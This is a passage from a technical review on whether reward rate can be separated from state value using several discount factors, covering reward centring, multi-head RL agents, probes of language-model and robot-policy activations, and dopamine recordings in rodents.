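| PPO | −42% | −7% | −46% | −2% |

The added 100 doesn't change the best policy, so the drop in performance in the fourth column must come from the learning process. Centring removes nearly all of that drop, which fits the idea that a large number common to every state is hard for the networks to learn. But Wan and colleagues tabulate only reward rates, and say of the learned values only that centring removed a significant part of the common term.

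Raising γ isolates the rate term less well because the agent also has to take more distant rewards into account. In another task, where a humanoid has to stand up from the floor and the environment never resets, SAC lost 56 per cent without centring and 51 per cent with it, so the rate term explains little of the loss. In their smaller tasks, Naik and colleagues found no such loss remaining after centring.

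Centring improved SAC by an average of 158 per cent across the 15 tasks, but most of that average came from one swimming task, where the improvement was 2,273 per cent. The median improvement was 3 per cent. On six Atari games, centring improved another algorithm, DQN, by an average of 11 per cent.

Some of these experiments come close to the test for a value signal. Naik and colleagues trained Q-learning on five versions of their server task, with −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 added to every reward. The learning curves differed greatly between versions without centring and were similar with it. In theory, adding 8 to every reward should raise the learned values by 80 at γ = 0.9 and by 800 at γ = 0.99. The published results for these versions are performance curves, which don't show whether the values rose by those amounts. Repeating the experiment and recording the values would answer this with little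 effort.

### Agents with several value heads

The Atari agents that Fedus and colleagues trained in 2019 have ten value heads on one shared layer, with a largest discount factor of 0.99. The paper gives a formula for that factor, and if the others follow the same pattern, their horizons run from about 33 to 100 steps. That range is narrow for separating reward rate from differential value. If each head had independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, using the heads with the shortest and longest horizons would give a standard deviation of 0.021 in the rate and 1.56 in the differential value, compared with 0.016 and 1.12 for horizons of 10 and 100 steps.

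Fedus and colleagues built the heads to imitate hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight falls quickly at first and then more slowly. They approximated it with a weighted sum of ordinary discounted values. An agent that acted on this sum beat Rainbow, the standard agent, in 14 of 19 games. A second agent learned all ten values but acted only on the one with the longest horizon, and it did nearly as well. The researchers concluded that the benefit came from learning several values at once, not from hyperbolic discounting. Across 60 games, with three training runs per game, the second agent scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on 3.

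None of this tests for a common rate term, which the heads wouldn't have anyway because Atari games end.

*Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) presents TD(Δ), a method that learns the differences between value heads directly. The first component estimates value at the shortest horizon. Each later component estimates how much value increases at the next horizon, which by default is twice as long. Adding the components up to a given horizon recovers the value at that horizon.

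If two neighbouring discount factors are γ₁ and γ₂, the component W = V₂ − V₁ satisfies

W(s) = E[(γ₂ − γ₁)V₁(s′) + γ₂W(s′)].

W is a discounted value, with the shorter-horizon value of the next state in place of the reward. It is also the numerator of the two-head estimate of the reward rate, so W/(H₂ − H₁) estimates the rate without any further subtraction. In the worker's original job, W for horizons of 10 and 20 is 9.96 on payday and 10.02 on the other two days. Dividing by 10 gives rates of 0.996 and 1.002.

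Learning the difference directly doesn't always change the result. Romoff and colleagues prove that, for linear value estimates with matching starting points and learning settings, the components add up to what ordinary temporal-difference learning would have produced. The method helps when each component has its own settings, because the components for short horizons can then be learned quickly and used to help train the longer ones. They report better performance on Atari games with frequent rewards.

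Training longer horizons from shorter ones also passes on the shorter ones' errors. If the short-horizon value has learned only half of its rate term, and the longer-horizon value W converges using it, W will also contain only half of its correct rate term, and the estimated rate will be half the true one. Because both horizons have reached the same fraction of their final values, only a comparison with the rewards the agent receives would reveal the error.

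The two multi-horizon agents from 2026 mentioned earlier cover wider ranges of horizons. The grid-world agent in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* has horizons of up to 512 steps but also learns an undiscounted value. That value is normally finite only if episodes end, and in that case there would be no common rate term. The spacing of Che and colleagues' horizons would suit the comparison, but their networks act as control heads.

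In 2017, Reinke and colleagues combined learners with different discount factors to imitate an estimate of average reward, or reward rate. That goal is closer to separating reward rate from state value than hyperbolic discounting is. Fedus and colleagues and Romoff and colleagues both cite this work.

### Why control heads give the wrong comparison

Each control head evaluates the policy that is best at its own discount factor, so the values from two heads can contain the reward rates of different policies. The agent may be following only one of those policies.

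Suppose the worker can choose between an odd job that takes a day and pays 1 coin, and a project that takes 20 days and pays 40 coins on the last day. The worker can't leave the project early. Repeating the project earns an average of 2 coins a day, twice as much as the odd job. At γ = 0.9, however, repeating the odd job forever is worth 10 and repeating the project forever is worth only 6.2. At γ = 0.99, the odd job is worth 100 and the project 181.5.

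The control heads would therefore give values of 10 and 181.5, whatever the worker does. The next table shows the estimates from these two heads and from evaluation heads at the moment of choosing.

| What the worker does | True rate | Rate from evaluation heads | Rate from control heads | True h | h from evaluation heads | h from control heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd jobs | 1 | 1.00 | 1.91 | 0 | 0 | −9.1 |
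| Projects | 2 | 1.95 | 1.91 | −19 | −13.3 | −9.1 |

If the worker does odd jobs, the control heads give nearly twice the true reward rate and make an ordinary day look much worse than average. Their estimates of the rate are fairly good if the worker does projects. The evaluation heads' errors in the second row occur because the project is too long for a horizon of 10.

Many agents choose actions using their longest-horizon head. Apart from any random exploration, that head evaluates the policy the agent follows, and only the shorter head evaluates a different one. The direction of the error is predictable because the best policy at the short horizon must have at least as high a value at that horizon as the agent's policy. If the short control head exceeds the correct value of the agent's policy by d, the estimated rate is too low by d/(H₂ − H₁) and the estimated differential value is too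 high by dH₂/(H₂ − H₁). In the worker's case d is 3.85, which lowers the rate by 0.04 and raises the differential value by 4.3.

Control heads cause no problem if the same policy is best at every discount factor, or if the agent has no choices to make. A researcher can check the first condition by comparing the highest-valued action under each head in the states the agent visits. If these actions always match, the heads are evaluating the same policy in those states. Near-ties can produce mismatches that hardly affect the values, so the size of the difference in value matters as well as how often the actions differ.

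Whether an agent's heads are control heads or evaluation heads depends on how they are trained. The Q-learning update includes the value of the best action in the next state. The heads are control heads if that action is chosen separately for each head using its own values, and evaluation heads if they all use the action the agent would take.

Schneckenreither's two sets of values are control heads, because each uses its own best next action. TD(Δ) has evaluation heads, because Romoff and colleagues define all its components for the agent's current policy. Fedus and colleagues' description is ambiguous, because they write the values at every discount factor under a single policy but also say they use standard Q-learning, which would normally give each head its own best action. Finding out which kind of head they used would require checking their training code.

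### Other changes to rewards and values

Wan and colleagues replaced each reward in their Atari tasks with its sign, so every positive reward became 1 and every negative reward became −1. They also measured performance with these signs, which keeps the reward rate and the values consistent.

As with clipping, a researcher should add any reward shift after taking the signs of the rewards. In the worker's original job, the signs of the three days' pay are 1, 0 and 0, which average one third. If the researcher first adds 0.1 to each day's pay, all three signs become 1, which triples the reward rate and removes the differences between days.

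A limit on the size of values can hide part of the rate term. Fedus and colleagues list settings that cap values at 10. Wan and colleagues' DQN agent earned about 0.143 per step in a continuing version of Ms. Pac-Man, which would give a rate term of 14.3 at γ = 0.99. With the cap, heads with horizons of 33 and 100 would output about 4.7 and 10, ignoring differences between states. The rate estimated from these two outputs would be 0.08 instead of 0.143, and more training would not correct it.

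Rescaling is easier to correct if the researcher knows the scale. If each head outputs (1−γ)V, the worker's payday values at γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99 are 1.107 and 1.010. Putting these directly into the two-head formula gives a reward rate of −0.001, while multiplying each by its horizon first gives the correct 0.999. Some networks keep adjusting each head's scale during training, so the researcher would need to record the scale along with the output.

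Sharing layers between heads could also make the short-horizon head less accurate than it would be in its own network, because Che and colleagues found that the longest-horizon head dominates. This would affect the estimate of differential value more than the estimate of reward rate, since the former depends mostly on the short-horizon head. No published comparison of these agents measures the error in either estimate.

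### Which agents could separate rate from value

Schneckenreither's algorithm and the centred versions of Q-learning estimate the reward rate without a second head. Naik and colleagues suggest using such an estimate to switch an agent to another discount factor. Adding the rate term for the new discount factor to the existing centred value immediately approximates the value at that discount factor. In the worker's job, the centred payday value at γ = 0.9 is 1.07 and the rate term at γ = 0.99 is 100, so the predicted value at γ = 0.99 is 101.07, against a true value of 101.01. Naik and colleagues propose this as future work and have not tested it in an agent that changes its discount factor.

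These agents could help check the two-head method. A researcher could train an ordinary agent with two evaluation heads on the same task and compare the slope between the heads with the separately learned rate. Both agents would have to follow the same policy, so a fixed policy such as the one in the seven-state experiment would be a sensible start.

Among the agents with several heads, TD(Δ) is the closest to being usable as it stands. It already learns the difference between evaluation heads, and its horizons can cover a wide range. It would need a continuing task instead of Atari games, and enough training with the policy held fixed for the longest-horizon component to converge. Fedus and colleagues' agents would need those changes too, along with a higher limit on values and confirmation that the heads evaluate the same policy. The separate Q-learning runs on the server task show the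 expected growth with horizon but don't provide two estimates of the same policy at the same moment.

A researcher can also add suitable heads to an agent that lacks them by freezing its network and policy, then training new evaluation heads on the shared layer while the agent continues to act. If the heads are linear and include a constant, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's result implies that each head's average output over the visited states will settle at ρ/(1−γ), even if the shared layer describes the states poorly. Such heads could measure how well the agent is doing overall and how good its current state is. They wouldn't show that the agent itself computes either quantity, because the researcher chose what they predict.

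## What probes of trained networks have found

Researchers have decoded value-like signals from language models, robot-control networks and agents with memory, but none of these results separates state value from reward rate. Each probe used a single discount factor or no discounting, no study varied the reward rate on its own, and most of the analyses would have missed anything common to every state.

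### Predicting success

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* looks for value in language models that answer maths and science questions. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, with no earlier reward, so the value of a half-written answer is close to the probability that it will be correct. The researchers trained a probe at γ = 0.99999, a horizon of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model writes one at a time). No answer could exceed 16,000 tokens, so discounting lowers these values by at most 15 per cent.

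The probe is a small neural network that reads the activations of one layer. Before the model has written anything, the probe ranks a question the model will answer correctly above one it will get wrong 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ranking by question length alone is right 62 per cent of the time, and is more accurate than the probe on the smallest of the four models. By the end of the answer, the probe's accuracy is above 80 per cent in most cases.

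The probe did about as well when it read fewer than 1 per cent of the layer's neurons, which the researchers call value neurons. Setting the top 1 per cent to zero in a single layer cut one model's accuracy on maths problems from 75 per cent to 20 per cent, averaged over four layers, while zeroing random neurons barely changed it. Zeroing the value neurons had little effect on factual recall in the one layer where the researchers tested it. The model's reasoning evidently depends on these neurons, but this doesn't show that they hold an estimate of success. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, partly because the selected neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations.

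Each question is a separate episode, so there is no reward rate to find. Suppose the questions formed one continuing task, with 500 tokens per answer and 75 per cent of answers correct. The rate term at γ = 0.99999 would then be 150, while the result of any one question could change the value by at most 1. The study's measure would still miss the rate term, because adding 150 to every prediction leaves the ranking unchanged. The study's second probe, for prediction errors, has a similar limitation because the researchers normalised each neuron's activity within each answer, which removes any signal that stays constant throughout the answer.

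An earlier study, *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2024), gave Llama 3 70B reinforcement-learning tasks in its prompt. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, and found features resembling prediction errors and action values. Manipulating these features changed the model's behaviour in predictable ways.

Robot policies are a harder case for a value probe, because many learn only to imitate recorded actions and never receive a reward. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) fitted linear probes to several such networks, using 1,400 successful and failed attempts at simulated household tasks. At each step, the target was γ raised to the number of steps left if the attempt succeeded, with γ = 0.99, and 0 if it failed.

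For the network Pi0.5, the probe explained 74 per cent of the target's variance in new attempts at familiar tasks and 55 per cent in unfamiliar tasks. Task identity explained almost none of the variance, and the fraction of the attempt completed explained only 3 per cent. But the figures were 67 and 51 per cent for CLIP, a general-purpose image model, and 56 and 39 per cent for a random projection. Much of the target can therefore be predicted without a network that controls a robot.

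Zhang and colleagues then compared pairs of moments from the same task and timestep, so the probe could not use either to order them. The main probe ordered 94 per cent of the pairs correctly, and ten further runs averaged 92 per cent. Shuffling the labels reduced accuracy to about 50 per cent. Matching the timesteps rules out a probe that tracks only elapsed time, but not one that tracks visible progress. At the same timestep, one robot may be holding the plate while another has missed it, and the camera image shows which.

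Changing the robot's instruction is a more demanding test. If the instruction switches to a different task when the robot is halfway through the first, a value signal should usually fall. Yet one probe's score was higher under the original instruction in only 54 per cent of cases, and with two other probes the average score rose slightly after the switch. These signals are hard to call value because they barely depend on what the robot is supposed to do.

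The researchers also used the probe to choose among 16 candidate actions. The robot then succeeded at pushing a plate 44 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent with random choices and 27 per cent with its normal ones. However, the selection rule also used a simulator to check which candidates succeeded and how much reward they earned, so the probe may account for only part of the improvement.

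When a task gives a reward only at the end, using several discount factors wouldn't help to find a reward rate. If success is certain and 50 steps away, the value is 0.005 at γ = 0.9, 0.61 at γ = 0.99 and 0.95 at γ = 0.999. The first tenfold increase in the horizon multiplies the value by 117, and the second multiplies it by 1.6. If success is 10 steps away, the same increases multiply it by 2.6 and 1.1. So a real value signal in these tasks would fail a test that expects the value to grow tenfold with each tenfold increase in the horizon.

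### Comparisons that cancel the reward rate

Luo and colleagues asked whether language-model agents can represent which of two actions is better and still choose the worse one. They needed only the difference between the two actions' values, and any reward rate cancels out of that difference.

One of their tasks is a simulated online shop, where the agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at the end for how well its purchase matches the instructions. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging the undiscounted rewards. They subtracted the activations for one product from those for another, then fitted a linear probe to predict which had the higher value. The probe was right about 80 per cent of the time. If the activations for both products contained the same estimate of reward rate, the subtraction would have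 removed it before the probe was fitted.

In the other task, the agent crosses a five-by-five grid with obstacles that it discovers as it goes. The probe predicted the remaining distance to the goal after each of the four moves. The four predictions could in principle share a common level, but the researchers scored only whether the best move ranked first.

Distance to the goal has no separate term for reward rate. Using distance as a value means losing 1 point per step, so a square n steps from the goal is worth −n. Adding 0.1 to every reward would change its value to −0.9n, which shrinks the differences between squares instead of raising every value by the same amount.

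Across three models, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34 to 58 per cent of grid states. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in less than 2 per cent. In the shop, the corresponding figures were 40 to 44 per cent and 8 to 13 per cent. The models' activations contain information that their choices don't reflect.

It is less clear whether the models had computed the values themselves, at least in the grid. Another linear readout recovered 96 to 98 per cent of the squares on the known map in the two larger models, so the distance probe may have done some of the route-finding itself. But Luo and colleagues point out that the probe still ranked moves correctly when obstacles forced a detour, where counting rows and columns gives the wrong answer.

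Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026), in *Hidden States as Value Gradients*, studied value gradients, which remove a common level in a different way. A value gradient is how much value would change if the physical state shifted slightly in each direction. The researchers trained agents with memory to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only one of its two variables. Costs accrued at every step of a 500-step episode, without discounting. The researchers then calculated the optimal gradients numerically and fitted a linear probe to predict them from each agent's memory.

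The main control was to predict the gradients from the true physical state, which explained 87 per cent of the variance. An agent that remembered the state perfectly but computed nothing about value could therefore score 87 per cent. After ordinary training, six types of network scored between 73 and 91 per cent, and only one scored clearly above the control for the states it had visited. Without that control, a score in the high eighties would have looked like strong evidence that a network computed value.

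Adding a training objective that pushed each agent's memory towards the gradient of its own value estimate raised the best score to 95 per cent. So networks can hold this information, but most didn't learn it from reward alone.

Adding a constant to every step's cost changes the total cost by the same amount in every physical state at a given time, so it leaves the gradient unchanged. In a continuing task, the rate term would disappear from the gradient for the same reason. A network that stored a perfect value gradient would therefore not respond to a reward shift at any discount factor, just like one that stored centred value.

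The table compares the tasks and analyses.

| Study and task | Discount factor | When rewards arrive | Would the analysis detect a constant offset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, questions | 0.99999 | At the end | No, it scores rankings |
| Zhang and colleagues, robot tasks | 0.99 | At the end | Yes in variance explained, no in paired comparisons |
| Luo and colleagues, shop | None | At the end | No, it subtracts one option from another |
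| Luo and colleagues, grid | None | Equivalent to a cost per step | No, it scores rankings |
| Leeftink and colleagues, oscillator | None | Every step | No, it uses gradients |

### The closest experiment to a usable test

A literature search found no study that decodes a reward rate from an artificial agent, and none that runs the scaling test on one by varying the discount factor and measuring how a decoded signal changes.

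An experiment on foraging comes closest to a suitable set-up. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) trained 12 agents with memory, three at each of four discount factors. Each agent moved between two patches in a simulated 3D world. A patch gave a reward of 1/30 on the first step and about 1 per cent less on each step after that. It refilled when the agent entered the other patch. Agents received no reward between patches.

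This task gives an agent a reason to track its reward rate. Without discounting, the best rule is to leave a patch when its current reward falls below the average for the whole environment. On average, the agents left about 16 steps later than they would have under this rule, and those with higher discount factors came closer to it. The agents also stayed longer when the patches were further apart, as the rule predicts.

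The researchers varied the reward rate by changing the distance between patches. An agent's total reward over 3,600 steps fell by 5.8 for each extra metre, or about 0.0016 per step. Between the shortest and longest distances tested, 6 and 12 metres, the reward rate therefore fell by about 0.01 per step, which would change the rate term by about 1 at γ = 0.99.

But distance also changes the differential values. The agents' leaving times imply an average reward of about 0.012 per step, and a typical journey took 58 steps. The differential value was therefore about 0.7 lower at the start of a journey than on arrival at a fresh patch, and a longer journey widens that gap. A clean test would keep the distance fixed and add a constant, such as 0.01, to every reward.

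The existing agents would easily detect such a shift because they receive their previous reward as an input, and the reward between patches would now be 0.01 instead of zero. Wispinski and colleagues trained each agent in 16 copies of the environment at once, so each copy could keep its own shift throughout training. A unit that repeats the last reward would also respond to the shift, but unlike a rate signal, its activity would also fall as the agent depleted a patch.

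The task would have to continue without resets, or the learning update would have to include the value of the last state when an episode reaches its time limit. This matters less when the discount horizon is short. At γ = 0.99, with at least 600 steps left, rewards after the end of the episode account for no more than 0.24 per cent of the rate term, so a researcher could discard the last 600 steps. At γ = 0.999, with 600 steps left, they could account for 55 per cent.

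The most awkward change is to the policy, because agents with different discount factors leave patches at different times. One solution is to have one trained agent do all the foraging and train separate networks to estimate the value of its policy, each with a different discount factor.

Value may also be easier to find in networks trained only to estimate it. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, compared two agents that had learned the same maze. In the agent that learned action values, activations were similar for equivalent positions, which have the same value. In the agent trained mainly to improve its policy directly, activations were similar for positions that called for the same move. This second agent's value estimates were also less accurate. A third agent learned values but collected its data the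 way the second did, and its activations resembled those of the first, which suggests that the training objective caused the difference.

Separate value networks don't act, so finding a value signal in them would validate the scaling test on a network built to contain value, but wouldn't show that an agent uses such a signal when it chooses. Showing that would require more than three agents at each discount factor, all acting on their own estimates, with reward rates and differential values measured separately for each agent's policy.

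## What recordings of dopamine neurons show

Recordings from mice suggest that individual dopamine neurons discount future rewards at different rates, much as an artificial agent can have several value heads with different discount factors. These neurons may therefore offer a natural way to compare discount factors. But neuroscientists have interpreted dopamine as a prediction error, as value and as reward rate, and these interpretations predict different responses to a change in reward rate.

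No recording of dopamine neurons has yet used values at several discount factors to separate reward rate from state value. The main experiment kept the reward rate fixed, and its analysis gave each neuron its own baseline, which hides any constant term. Even in a perfect recording, prediction errors need not grow with the horizon when the values used to compute them do.

### Three interpretations of dopamine

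The prediction-error interpretation is about brief bursts of firing. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to an unexpected reward. Once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, the neurons respond to the cue instead, and their firing dips if the reward does not arrive.

The reward-rate interpretation concerns tonic dopamine, the slowly changing background level of dopamine. Niv and colleagues proposed that this level tracks average reward and sets how vigorously an animal works, according to *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* (2022). In a study by Beierholm and colleagues, described in the same review, people responded faster when their average reward rate was higher, and the link was stronger in those who had taken L-DOPA, a drug that the brain converts into dopamine. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who lose dopamine neurons, move as though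 they underestimate how much they lose by taking longer, according to *Computational Modeling of Parkinson's Disease Across Scales* (2026).

A third pattern supports the value interpretation. Lloyd and Dayan describe an experiment by Howe and colleagues in which dopamine concentration rose gradually as rats ran through a maze towards a reward. Value should rise as a reward gets closer, but a fully predictable rise is hard to explain as a prediction error.

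An average of prediction errors could also serve as a reward-rate signal. *Safety out of control* (2016) points out that the average prediction error equals the average reward, so the brain might obtain tonic dopamine by averaging the bursts. This works if the errors are calculated without discounting and without subtracting ρ. Discounted errors average to zero once learning is complete.

### Neurons with different discount factors

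The best evidence for several discount factors comes from Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*. They trained mice to associate four odours with water that arrived 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds later. A neuron with a low discount factor should respond strongly only to the odour with the shortest delay, while one with a high discount factor should respond to all four.

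For a delay of τ seconds, they fitted each neuron's response to the odour with

firing rate = b + aγ^τ,

where b is the neuron's baseline and a is its gain, or how strongly its firing responds to value. They recorded 78 neurons and analysed the 50 that met their criteria, one of which was that the fit had to predict trials it had not used. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

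Here γ applies to each second of delay instead of each step, and the horizon in continuous time is −1/ln γ, or 1.7 seconds at γ = 0.56. Neurons with γ one standard deviation below and above the average have horizons of about 1.0 and 3.8 seconds.

In the second task, mice watched a virtual track move past at a constant speed and received water after 7.35 seconds. Of the 90 neurons recorded, 53 increased their firing as the reward approached, 32 decreased it, and 5 had no significant trend. Masset and colleagues explained these differences with a single value curve and a different discount factor, γ, for each neuron. As the mouse moves forward, value rises, which raises the prediction error, but discounting the next moment's value lowers it, and γ determines the balance between the two effects. The fitted discount factors averaged 0.42 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.23.

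The researchers recorded 43 neurons in both tasks, and the two estimates of each neuron's discount factor had a correlation of 0.45. When they repeated the fits on random halves of the trials, the average correlation was 0.34. The agreement is moderate, but the estimates come from different kinds of activity, a burst after an odour in one task and a gradual change along a track in the other. The agreement suggests that the discount factor, or something like it, is a property of the neuron and not just of the task.

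### How reward rate enters a prediction error

The predicted effect of reward rate depends on whether each neuron has its own value function or all neurons share one. The derivations here are new, as are later ones without a cited source.

Suppose first that neuron i has a discount factor γᵢ and its own value function Vᵢ. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, proposed a model of this kind, in which many small learners each have their own discount factor, values and prediction error. The error is

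δᵢ = r + γᵢVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s).

Now write Vᵢ as the rate term plus centred value, ρ/(1−γᵢ) + Cᵢ. The next state's rate term is multiplied by γᵢ and the current state's is subtracted, which leaves −(1−γᵢ) × ρ/(1−γᵢ), or −ρ. The error is therefore

δᵢ = r − ρ + γᵢCᵢ(s′) − Cᵢ(s).

Reward rate enters the prediction error as −ρ, whatever the neuron's discount factor. If a researcher adds 0.1 to every reward and waits for learning to finish, r and ρ both rise by 0.1 and the error doesn't change. The values used to compute the errors would still grow with the horizon as expected, but recordings of the errors wouldn't show this growth.

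The horizon does affect the total error during learning. Suppose the earlier learner, with one estimate for all states, has a learning rate of 0.1. When every reward rises by 0.1, its error first rises by 0.1 at any discount factor, and this extra error then shrinks as the value estimate adjusts. The estimate has further to rise when the horizon is longer, so the extra errors add up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. Comparing these totals between neurons would require knowing that the neurons learn equally fast.

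Suppose instead that all the neurons use the same value function, made up of a constant m and a part C that varies between states. Then

δᵢ = r + γᵢC(s′) − C(s) − (1−γᵢ)m.

The constant now affects each neuron differently, and it affects neurons with short horizons most. Suppose three neurons have discount factors of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, and learning averages their errors to update the shared value. The shared value settles at the level for the average discount factor, about 0.80, which has a horizon of 4.9. The table shows how each neuron's error changes after 0.1 is added to every reward and learning finishes.

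| Neuron's γ | Each neuron has its own value function | All neurons share one value function |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.146 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +0.051 |
| 0.99 | 0 | +0.095 |

When the horizon grows tenfold, the values in neither column do, so under both models the prediction error does not behave like raw value.

Masset and colleagues also describe an intermediate model, in which neurons partly share their estimate of the next state's value but each keeps its own estimate for the current state. Learning still brings each neuron's average error to zero, so a lasting reward shift again doesn't affect the average errors after learning. The shared model gives a different result only because a single value function can't bring the average error to zero at several discount factors at once.

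### Why the fitted baselines hide the constant

For the virtual track, Masset and colleagues mainly used a shared value function. In continuous time, apart from a small correction for the time step, their formula is

firing rate = bᵢ + aᵢ × (dV/dt + V ln γᵢ),

where dV/dt is how fast value is rising. If we add a constant m to V everywhere on the track, dV/dt stays the same and the neuron's predicted firing changes by aᵢm ln γᵢ at every moment. The baseline bᵢ can cancel this exactly, within the limits that the researchers set on the baselines and values. The shape of a neuron's activity can still indicate its discount factor, but the fit can't determine the constant part of value.

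A model in which each neuron had its own value function gave similar results. This fit used firing rates normalised for each neuron, which removes differences in baseline and scale. The data therefore don't show which of the two models is right, although the models make different predictions about reward rate.

The researchers interpret the responses in the odour task as coming from neurons with separate value functions, but the baseline again absorbs anything common to the four odours. That includes the value of later trials, because the researchers adjusted the gap between trials so that each started 17 to 20 seconds after the last, whatever the delay. This also kept the reward rate the same for every odour.

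The rate term would be small in this task. With one reward about every 18.5 seconds and a horizon of 1.7 seconds, value averages only about 0.09 of a reward, compared with about 0.71 just after the odour for the shortest delay. A typical neuron in the sample discounts a reward 17 seconds away almost to zero, so these neurons are poorly suited to measuring the long-run reward rate.

Masset and colleagues used the differences between neurons to separate two other quantities, the size of a reward and its timing. A small reward soon and a large one later can have the same value at one discount factor, but their values differ at other discount factors. The researchers could estimate when the water would arrive from the neurons' responses to each odour. They first subtracted each neuron's fitted baseline and scaled its largest response to 1. These steps suit a calculation about timing, but they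 remove the constant needed to test for reward rate.

### Holding a value-like input steady

Controlling the input to the dopamine neurons is a more direct way to examine the constant term. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) did this in mice in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, using light to activate D1 neurons in the striatum, the main brain region that receives dopamine. In a separate experiment, they had paired an odour with stimulation of dopamine fibres, and D1 neurons gradually became more active after the odour, as a value signal should.

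The researchers then activated D1 neurons for three seconds at 5, 10 or 20 pulses per second. Dopamine rose briefly, then fell below its normal level and stayed there while the stimulation continued. Faster pulses produced a lower plateau.

This fits a discounted prediction error. In continuous time, when value V is steady and there is no reward, the error is V ln γ. This is zero when γ = 1, but when γ is below 1 it is negative and becomes more so as V rises. A model that allowed γ to be below 1 predicted new data better than one that responded only to changes in D1 activity.

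Campbell and colleagues estimated a discount factor of 0.53 per second from the spiking of dopamine neurons. This is close to the average of 0.56 in the odour task. They also cite an estimate of about 0.9 by Sousa and colleagues. These discount factors correspond to horizons of 1.6, 1.7 and 9.5 seconds, so the third estimate differs from the other two far more than it may appear to.

The experiment shows that the circuit can turn a constant input into the negative term in the formula, but not how large that input would be during a real task. If each neuron received its own fully learned value, neurons with longer horizons would receive proportionally larger inputs, and the constant term would average −ρ in all of them. In the experiment, the researchers chose the input, and there was no reward rate for it to match.

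### When value can pass for reward rate

Tonic dopamine might represent value in a form that does the same job as reward rate. In the worker's errand, each extra day costs ρ coins of lost pay. Lloyd and Dayan work out the corresponding cost for an animal that discounts. If it takes τ steps over an action that leads to a state worth V, the delay reduces that value to γ^τV. The loss is

(1−γ^τ)V ≈ τ(1−γ)V,

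when γ is close to 1. The quantity (1−γ)V therefore takes the place of ρ in deciding how fast to act. If the worker returns from the errand on payday in the original job, (1−γ)V is 1.01 at γ = 0.99, and the best time to spend on the errand is about 1.99 days instead of 2.

The L-DOPA result doesn't establish that dopamine represents reward rate. A higher average reward raises both the reward rate ρ and the rescaled value (1−γ)V, and a signal for either one could make people respond faster. A reward shift can't separate the two either, so the evidence has to come from differences between states, such as a rise in the signal as a reward approaches. In the job that pays 30 coins every thirtieth day, the reward rate is always 1, but rescaled value varies as follows:

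| γ | (1−γ)V on the day after payday | (1−γ)V on payday |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

At γ = 0.999 the rise has almost disappeared.

Lloyd and Dayan simulated (1−γ)V at γ = 0.98 and reproduced the main features of Howe and colleagues' recordings. The simulated signal rose towards the goal, reached the same peak in short and long mazes, peaked higher for larger rewards, and stopped rising when the simulated animal stopped moving. However, it was too smooth and followed pauses less closely than the real signal did.

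The recording method also makes value easier to detect than reward rate. Howe and colleagues used voltammetry, which measures changes in dopamine concentration relative to a baseline that can drift. A steady reward-rate signal would be hard to distinguish from that baseline, while a rise over several seconds is easy to see. The absence of a constant signal in their recordings is therefore weak evidence against a reward-rate signal.

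Results can also depend on whether researchers measure firing or dopamine release. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* (Mohebi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence in its discussion that dopamine release in the ventral striatum can be lower during long periods of scarce reward even when the neurons' firing doesn't change. Local control of release may add a signal for value or reward rate that recordings of firing would miss.

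### Memory and horizon change together

Mohebi and colleagues measured dopamine release in the dorsolateral, dorsomedial and ventral striatum of rats. For each region, they estimated one time scale for past rewards and another for future rewards.

To measure how far back past rewards influence the dopamine response, the researchers used a task in which a rat's chance of reward changed without warning. A sound that signals a reward should cause a smaller prediction error when recent rewards have led the rat to expect one. The researchers calculated running averages of past reward over different lengths of time and found which one best predicted the size of the dopamine response. The best average covered the shortest time in the dorsolateral striatum and the longest in the ventral striatum.

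To measure the second, they trained five other rats with tones that predicted a possible reward after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. As the delay increased, responses to the tones fell fastest in the dorsolateral striatum and slowest in the ventral striatum, so the regions had the same order on both measures.

Standard theory doesn't require a longer memory for past rewards in order to look further ahead, because the discount factor is independent of the learning rate, which sets that memory. Mohebi and colleagues suggest that looking further ahead may require more past data, since the next minute's reward is easier to predict with several earlier minutes to learn from.

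The link between memory and horizon seriously confounds a test of scaling. Suppose the reward rate steps up by 1 reward per second, and two regions estimate it with memories of 10 and 100 seconds. After 30 seconds the estimates have risen by 0.95 and 0.26. If each region multiplies its estimate by a horizon equal to its memory, the values have risen by 9.5 and 25.9. The rise in value is only 2.7 times larger in the region with the tenfold longer horizon, and the rise in estimated rate is smaller there, though it would eventually be the same in both regions. Waiting about five times the longest memory, or 500 seconds here, would bring both signals within 1 per cent of their final levels.

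Even then, response sizes would be hard to compare between regions, because the brightness of the dopamine sensor depends on how much of it the cells produce and where the optical fibre sits. Mohebi and colleagues therefore divided each region's responses by its response to an unpredicted reward. This is reasonable for comparing discounting, but it removes the absolute scale. A ratio of two responses from the same region, as in the scale-free test described earlier, would not need that scale.

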